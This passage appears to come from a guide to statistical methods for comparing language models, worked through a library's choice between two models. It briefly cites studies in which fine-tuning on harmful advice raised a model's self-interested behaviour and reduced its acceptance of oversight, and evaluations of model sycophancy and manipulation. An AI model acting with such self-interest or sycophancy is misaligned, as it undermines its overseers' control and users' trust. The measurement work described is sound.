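Suppose models A and B each answer 100 requests five times, and A leads by 5 points over the 500 outputs per model. The staff should first average each model's five results for each request. If A passes a request four times out of five and B passes it twice, the difference for that request is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This gives 100 differences, and the standard error of A's lead is their standard deviation divided by √100.

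With the library's earlier variances, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the interval runs from about −2 to +12. If the staff treated the 500 pairs of outputs as independent, they would get a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of about +1 to +9. A's lead would then look significant only because they had counted each request five times. Miller warns against pooling answers like this.

McNemar's test doesn't work on fractions such as 0.4. The staff could instead use a *permutation test*, which evalci offers. If the models were equally good, A's and B's results on any request could just as easily have been swapped. The software therefore randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each request's difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one.

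Repeats can also be used to check the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The library could run A twice and apply its whole analysis to the results. If the analysis regularly finds a significant gap between the two runs, there is a fault in the grading or the calculation.

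Total scores can stay almost the same while many individual results change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18.

If several requests come from one source, such as five wordings of a question about opening hours, the staff need a *clustered* standard error. They subtract the average gap from each request's difference, add up the results within each source and square each source's total. They then add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of requests. If A passes all five wordings and the other model fails all five, each difference is 1, and subtracting the average gap of 0.08 leaves 0.92. Five independent requests would add 5 × 0.92², or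 4.2, to the sum of squares, but five wordings from one source add (5 × 0.92)², or 21.2.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for single models' scores on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51. Kotawala applied the same kind of correction to the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, grouping the questions into 14 subjects. The correction increased the number of gaps too small for the benchmark to detect reliably from 4 of the 9 to 6.

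The formula needs a reasonable number of sources. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were still too narrow in small samples, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters contained the true value as often as they should. If the staff have only five or ten sources, they should collect more before they trust any interval.

### Two system prompts

Under the long prompt, A passed 55 requests and B passed 61, so the gap changed from +8 to −6. To calculate the uncertainty of this 14-point interaction, the staff can subtract each request's gap under the short prompt from its gap under the long one. If A passes a request only under the short prompt and B passes it only under the long one, the gap is +1 under the short prompt and −1 under the long one, so the difference is −2. The differences average −0.14 over all 100 requests, and the standard error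 is again their standard deviation divided by √100.

The four pass rates alone don't show how the two gaps vary together. If the gaps were independent and each had a standard error of 5.0 points, the interaction would have a standard error of √(5.0² + 5.0²), or about 7 points. Its interval would run from about −28 to 0, making it borderline significant. The average gap across the two prompts is 1 point, with a standard error half as large (about 3.6 points using unrounded figures) and an interval from about −6 to +8. The staff therefore have some evidence that the prompt changes which model does better, but they can't tell which model is better on average.

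The gaps are probably not independent, because requests that favor A under one prompt will often favor it under the other. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would fall to 6.0 points for the interaction and rise to 4.1 points for the average. The staff have to calculate both standard errors from the full table of results.

To draw a conclusion about short and long prompts in general, the staff need to treat the wordings as a sample too. In the crossed design, with three wordings of each type, the average interaction was −7 points, and the variation in A's lead between wordings gives it a standard error of 3.3 points. Because there are so few wordings, the staff should multiply the standard error by about 2.8 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval from −16 to +2. Even though this calculation leaves out uncertainty from the choice of the 100 requests, the wordings vary too much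 to settle whether prompt length affects A's lead.

### Several models and several tests

Each comparison of equally good models has a 5 percent chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one rises quickly with the number of models, since six models already make 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19 percent of the simulations. This is lower than the 26 percent expected from six independent tests because each model appears in three of the pairs, which makes the tests related.

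The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0033 for 15 tests. *Holm's method* also limits the chance of any false finding to 5 percent but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes applied both to six older open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro. The models scored between 23.8 and 29.1 percent. Of the 15 gaps between pairs of models, five were significant without a correction and three with either method. One of those three just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0034, in a more elaborate analysis that treated subjects and questions as random samples. Since two reasonable analyses disagreed, the order of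 those two models is best left open.

Published rankings have the same weakness. Chandrahas reanalyzed nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas couldn't use a paired test, which might have found some of these gaps significant.

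Even with two models, the library has four tests: the gap under each of the two prompts, the average gap and the interaction. The plan named only the gap under the short prompt, so that test needs no correction. If the staff want to make claims from all four, they should correct for four tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. The smallest p-value, about 0.05 for the interaction, would then not be significant.

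Deciding which tests belong together isn't always this easy. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* handles the problem well by reporting Holm's correction twice, once for all 40 tests and once for the 28 the researchers had planned in writing.

### Stopping when the result looks good

If the staff grade ten requests at a time, test the gap after each batch and stop as soon as p is below 0.05, the repeated testing makes them more likely to get a significant result by chance. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which researchers tested their data after 10 observations and then up to four more times, after every 10 additional observations. The false-positive rate rose from 5 percent to as much as 14.3 percent.

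More frequent checks make the problem worse. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* (Albers, 2019) simulated two identical groups and ran a test after every new pair of observations. By 25 observations per group, more than a quarter of the simulations had produced a significant difference. Anyone who continues for long enough is certain to get one. The measured gap is also too large on average, because the researcher stops when chance has pushed it up. A large first batch doesn't solve this. In simulations in *Big little lies*, checking after every observation still produced many false positives when the minimum sample was 100.

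The staff can check the results early if they plan for it. Albers gives the example of checking after 50 observations and again after 100. Using a significance threshold of 0.029 for both checks, instead of 0.05, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent.

*Anytime-valid* tests let the staff check the results after every request. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains them in terms of betting. Suppose someone starts with one dollar and, before each disagreement between the models, stakes 30 percent of their money on A at even odds. If A is no better than B, the bets aren't favorable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The staff could therefore stop and declare A better the first time the money reached 20 dollars. With 17 wins and 9 losses, the bettor ends with 1.3¹⁷ × 0.7⁹, or about 3.50 dollars.

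This freedom costs power. In Kotawala's analysis, the threshold for a significant result roughly doubled. The method makes more sense for leaderboards that keep adding new runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs together, always among the same three closely matched models. Their anytime-valid method confirmed the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after only two runs and left the rest open. (The result applies to those problems only, since new runs don't provide new questions.)

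A simpler option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops Bayesian rules for this. The requests must come in random order, and the paper warns that Inspect, a widely used evaluation program, doesn't shuffle them by default. It also argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid under any stopping rule, because they depend only on the data and the prior. That is correct for someone who accepts the prior, but the Bayesian rules don't keep the rate of false findings at 5 percent.

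### Preference votes and the Bradley–Terry model

The staff could use preferences as a second check on the 45 requests that both models passed. Suppose a grader prefers A's answer on 14 of them and B's on 10, and calls the other 21 ties. A wins 58 percent if the staff drop the ties, and 54 percent if they count each tie as half a win for each model. With two models, the same one leads either way, but the apparent size of the lead depends on the rule, so the staff should report all three counts. McNemar's test works here as well, with the 24 decided votes as the coin tosses, and gives a p-value of 0.54.

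With more than two models, some will have faced stronger opponents than others, and a simple win rate is unfair to them. The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this by giving each model a strength score, θ, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Odds multiply in this statistical model, so if A beats B with odds of 14 to 10 and B beats a third model, C, with odds of 3 to 2, A should beat C with odds of 2.1 to 1, or 68 percent of the time, even if A and C were never compared directly. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, so it fails if C does well on exactly the requests where A is weak.

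The basic model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena, the voting site, counts a tie as one win and one loss for each language model, and counts every decided vote twice so that all votes carry equal weight.

A ranking based on many thousands of votes can still depend on a few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for the votes with the most influence on a ranking, removes them and recalculates the scores. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003 percent, changed the top model. Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places, and in both of the removed votes one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such an unexpected loss lowers a score much more than a loss to a close rival.

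Removing 9 of 49,938 votes by LLM judges also changed the leader, so human voting was not clearly the cause of the instability. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes to change its top model, and they suggest the questions and the expert graders as likely reasons.

The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that Chatbot Arena's whole ranking is arbitrary. The method finds the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect.

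The percentage of votes removed is also a poor guide to how certain a result is. To put B ahead of A in the library's main comparison, someone would have to remove nine of the requests that only A passed, or 9 percent of the data. By that measure, the library's result looks far more solid than Chatbot Arena's, yet A's lead of eight requests isn't statistically significant, because chance alone can easily produce a lead that size in a small sample.

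## What a modest sample can and cannot show

A's lead of eight requests isn't significant, but the library's 200 outputs still support some claims. The table shows what can be learned from four sample sizes if each model gives one output per request and the paired variance is 0.25, as in the library's plan. In the two columns about leads, a tie counts as half a lead.

| Requests | Better model leads if it is 3 points better | Better model leads if it is 10 points better | Tester sees a behavior that occurs in 5% of a model's outputs | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
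|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 81% | 64% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 66% | 92% | 92% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 73% | 98% | 99% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 85% | over 99% | over 99% | 1.0% |

Twenty requests are enough to find a broken setup. If a template fault spoils one output in five, 99 percent of such samples will include at least one spoiled output. A difference between models will be significant only if it is large, because the exact McNemar test requires at least six disagreements that all favor the same model, which is a 30-point lead.

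With 50 requests, the staff can describe a model's common habits, such as its usual response length or a tendency to refuse, and estimate its pass rate to within about 14 points. With 100, that margin falls to about 10 points, and the staff can usually detect a 14-point gap between the models. These figures apply only to the whole sample, and any conclusion about the 20 legal and medical questions in it still rests on only 20 requests. With 300 requests, the staff can usually detect the 8-point gap that would change their decision, but not a 3-point one.

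Small models are often closer than that. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where most scored between 27 and 40 percent, and checked how often a small subset of the questions put two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 25 questions, the order was reliable (right at least 80 percent of the time) only for models at least 5 points apart, and 51 percent of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, most ways of choosing the subset did not reliably order the closest 21 percent of pairs. Picking especially informative questions helped in very small subsets, but random sampling did about as well once the subset had about 250 questions.

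A modest sample can often identify the better of two models without showing that the difference is statistically significant. With 100 requests, the better model will lead 80 percent of the time if it is truly about 4 points better, but it must be 14 points better for the lead to be significant 80 percent of the time. A library that has to choose a model to install can reasonably use a lead as a guide even when that lead is much too small to publish as a finding.

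No number of requests under the short prompt would have revealed that A falls behind under the long one.

### When no failures appear

Suppose a model gives 50 independent outputs and none contains a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in N outputs is (1 − q)^N. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is therefore

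upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a model produces no failures in 50 outputs, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8 percent. For 100 outputs without a failure, the bound is 3.0 percent. The bound is roughly 3/N, where N is the number of outputs. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs 2,995 outputs without a failure, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms from a detector of AI-written text.

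*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) properly reports a result of zero false positives among 20 components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent for the false positive rate, which is within the 20 percent tolerance set beforehand, and adds that the result doesn't mean the evaluator never produces false positives.

The number of outputs, N, must include only those where the failure could have happened. If 10 of the library's 100 questions are medical and A gives no harmful advice on them, N is 10. The result is compatible with harmful advice on up to 26 percent of medical questions.

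A sample with no failures can still be strong evidence that failures are not common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of this evidence by comparing how likely the result would be under two possible failure rates. No failures in 100 outputs is about 62 times as likely if the rate is 1 percent as if it is 5 percent. But it is only about 2.2 times as likely at 0.2 percent as at 1 percent, so the same result does little to distinguish those two rates.

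Comparing two models on rare failures takes far more data than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. A tester needs about 4,670 prompts per model to reliably detect the difference between a 1 percent failure rate and a 0.5 percent one. If model A has no failures in the library's sample and model B has two, that is very little evidence that A is safer.

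The formula also assumes independent outputs from the kind of requests the model will receive. Fifty answers to ten questions aren't independent, since a model that handles a question safely once will probably do so again. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula, because the exact calculation works only for a whole number of independent trials. When counting rare failures, a small team is safest using one output per request.

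Kaur also compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. A clean result on such prompts sets no limit on failures in ordinary use unless the tester has some reason to think that the two go together. (Real attacks may look more like the benchmarks, which Kaur couldn't check.)

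### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose A is truly 3 points better than B, and many libraries each compare them on 100 requests of their own. The standard error is 5 points, so a result is significant only if the measured gap is at least 9.8 points. Every library that finds a significant lead for A will report a gap more than three times the true one.

The table extends the calculation to other sample sizes, treating the measured gaps as a bell curve around the true gap of 3 points.

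| Requests | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant gaps | Significant results that favor the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 17 points | 12% |
| 100 | 9% | 12 points | 6% |
| 300 | 18% | 7 points | under 1% |
| 2,000 | 77% | 3.4 points | almost none |

If only the libraries with significant results publish them, readers will conclude that A is about 12 points better. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme simulation by Gelman and Carlin. In a study with 6 percent power, significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24 percent of them had the wrong sign.

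Small samples can exaggerate preferences in the same way. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, imagine that 65 percent of all people prefer system B to system A. With 25 raters, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72 percent, choose B, so any significant result in favor of B overstates the preference for it. With 100 raters, 61 percent is enough.

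*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, October 2026) measures changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as accepting human oversight. In a preliminary run over seven tendencies, training on harmful advice appeared to raise self-interested behavior by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that tendency for the main study partly because the shift was so clear, wrote new questions for it, and measured a rise of 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with the second, but Kaplan notes that some shrinkage is expected when a researcher picks a result for its size.

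The top scorer's result tends to overstate how good it is, even when no significance test is used to pick it. If A and B were equally good, whichever led in a sample of 100 would lead by 4 points on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 public benchmarks by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the tasks and ranking the models again. The top scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than that.

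The simplest protection is to test again on new requests. If the library tries ten models on 100 requests, it should then run the top two on fresh requests and report only the results from that second run.

### Failing to find a difference doesn't show equality

The library's p-value of 0.17 doesn't show that A and B are equally good. A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rules out this mistake in its registered plan: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

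An *equivalence test* checks whether the gap is small enough not to matter. The staff first choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something practical, such as an energy budget, instead of a round number. The library already has such a margin, the 8-point gain that would justify waiting for the slower model, A.

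The usual method is *two one-sided tests*. One tests whether A's lead is below +8 and the other whether it is above −8, each at the 5 percent level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −8 and +8. Some guides use the stricter 95 percent interval instead. The table applies this method, with the 90 percent interval, to the library's result and to three invented results from a larger study.

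| Requests | A's lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | −1.9 to 17.9 | −0.3 to 16.3 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 1 | −2.1 to 4.1 | −1.6 to 3.6 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.9 to 8.1 | 2.4 to 7.6 | A is better, but not by enough to matter |
| 1,000 | 14 | 10.9 to 17.1 | 11.4 to 16.6 | A is better by enough to matter |

A gap can be both real and unimportant, as in the third result. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's scores in the two languages on 900 matched puzzles. Four of the twelve models showed a significant difference of up to 4.8 points, but all twelve passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

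With 100 requests and the usual variance, the library couldn't have shown that the models were equivalent within 8 points, because even a measured gap of zero would have had a 90 percent interval of −8.2 to +8.2 points. If the models are equal, the staff need about 335 requests for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 8 points, and about 2,400 for the same chance of showing it within 3.

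The library only needs to know whether the faster model, B, is much worse than A, because it would be happy to find that B is better. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether B could be worse by 8 points or more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires the upper end of the 95 percent interval to be below that margin. The library's interval reaches almost +18, so this test is inconclusive too.

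Passing an equivalence test means little if the margin was chosen after the results, because researchers can always pick one just wide enough. In the October study, Kaplan computed the equivalence bounds afterwards and acknowledges this. Readers can still use them to see how large a change could have gone unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. Kaplan (2026) did set the margin first in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, published a month earlier. The margin was 0.3 points on a 7-point rating scale, and the study compared Qwen2.5-7B with compressed versions of itself on 220 prompts. A 4-bit version differed by 0.01 points and passed the equivalence test, while a 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower.

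### Comparing a model with itself

Both of Kaplan's studies rely on the null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference between them is zero, so the measured difference shows how much noise the study contains.

Noise between runs of the same model can be surprisingly large. In the September study, Qwen2.5-7B was run twice at temperature 0.7 and solved 19 of 27 mathematics problems the first time and 15 the second. That gap of 15 percentage points could have been mistaken for a difference between two models. On the judge's 7-point scale, over all 220 prompts, the two runs differed by only 0.05 points, and the interval for that difference included zero.

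In a second kind of null test, Kaplan ran a method that speeds up a model but, in theory, leaves the probability of every output unchanged. During development, differences in its scores revealed two bugs whose effects would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small unexplained difference of 0.14 points remained.

In the October study, 40 versions and configurations of two small models answered every question twice. For self-interest, the 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 null tests, the number expected by chance.

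A method that always reported zero difference would pass every null test, so a study also needs a *positive control*, a comparison where a difference is expected. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. The resulting model gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 12 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, with an interval of 8 to 17 points.

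The same study shows that a finding of "no change" may hold only for the settings tested. A model trained on a mix of one-quarter correct and three-quarters harmful answers scored within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower.

The library can copy both checks in an afternoon.

1. Run A a second time on the same 100 requests under the short prompt, with a new random seed and the same temperature. (At temperature 0, a second run may simply repeat the first, which makes the test useless.)
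2. Give the new outputs random codes and mix them with the others before anyone grades them.
3. Calculate the gap between A's two runs and its interval exactly as for A and B.
4. For the positive control, copy 20 outputs that should pass and put a wrong fact or a fourth sentence into each. The grader should fail nearly all of them.

With the output variance from the library's pilot, the gap between A's two runs has a standard error of about 4 points, so the runs could easily differ by 6 or 7 points by chance. If the gap is much larger than 8, the staff should look for a fault, such as a changed setting or a grader who became stricter. The confidence interval will exclude zero by chance in one null test in twenty, so they should repeat a failed test before they check the whole setup.

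A null test can't reveal a grader that favors A over B, because the favoritism applies equally to both of A's runs and cancels out. So the staff still need the separate check of the grader's mistakes on each model.

### A five-day study for $80

In 2026, a small team on an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording a request changes how honest, manipulative or sycophantic (eager to please) a model appears. They wanted to know whether larger models are less affected, and whether deep changes in tone or framing matter more than typos.

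One team tested 14 models with three evaluations. Two of the evaluations used only two base requests each, and the third used only three. Each model answered every base request 20 times and each of its 26 reworded versions four times. If the team ran every version of every request, this comes to about 12,000 outputs. The full run cost roughly $80, in addition to about 100 hours of work.

The results were too inconsistent to support either idea. On the sycophancy evaluation, however, rewording the request changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original request did. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised sycophancy, especially in the less capable models, but a few weak Llama models seemed to account for most of that pattern.

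The participants acknowledged that many scores were close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change. They also worried that they were cherry-picking when they singled out the hypothetical framing. With 14 models, 26 rewordings and three evaluations, there were 1,092 combinations, so separate tests would produce about 55 significant results by chance alone. The participants also acknowledged that having so few base requests limited how far the findings applied. They had kept the number low so they could run the repeats needed to measure the error.

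An evaluation with two base requests used 248 outputs per model, which the team could have divided differently. The repeats measured only output noise. The library's invented variances show roughly how much the evaluation lost as a result, although the team's own variances may have been quite different.

| Base requests | Rewordings | Outputs for each original request | Outputs for each reworded request | Standard error of one rewording's effect |
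|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 20 | 4 | 23 points |
| 8 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 15 points |
| 31 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 points |

With two requests, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 20 points. Using more base requests, with fewer repeats and far fewer rewordings, would therefore have helped most. The team would have needed time to write and check those requests in a five-day project, but the amount of computing would have stayed about the same.

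The study's data did support the modest conclusion that rewording can change a model's score on at least one of these evaluations, and that result justified spending $80 on a pilot.

### Wording the result

After the comparison, someone at the library might write, "Model A is better than model B. It answered 62 percent of questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for model B, and never gave unsafe medical advice."

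The first sentence turns an uncertain lead under one prompt into a general fact. The second leaves out that a pass also required following the system prompt, and its last claim rests on ten medical questions. A correct version is longer:

"We drew 100 questions at random from last year's visitor log. Under our short system prompt, A passed 62 and B passed 54, a lead of 8 points for A (95 percent interval −2 to +18). This doesn't establish that either model is better or that they are equally good. Under a longer prompt, B led by 6 points. Neither model gave harmful advice on the ten medical questions, which is compatible with each giving harmful advice on up to 26 percent of such questions."

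The staff can still decide. If they planned to install the faster model when there was no clear difference, they install B, but they shouldn't announce that B is as good as A.

Standards for reporting such comparisons are still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, the US standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". To check the library's result, a reader needs at least the following.

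| Item | What the library discloses |
|---|---|
| Plan | The dated plan, every later change, and any prompts, models or analyses that the staff tried and dropped |
| Setup | The settings log, and the full text that each model received for one request |
| Requests | Where they came from, how the staff chose them, and the questions themselves with personal details removed |
| Counts | Requests, outputs per request and exclusions for each model, and the four counts of requests that both, one or neither model passed |
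| Grading | The scoring rule, who graded, whether they were blind, and how often they agreed |
| Uncertainty | The interval, the name of the test, the margin and when the staff chose it, and the result of the null test |
| Data | The table with one row per output, and the outputs themselves |

The counts behind a rate matter. Kaur describes a safety test in the published report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts with a harmful response, which is 1.2 percent, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave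 both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact total.
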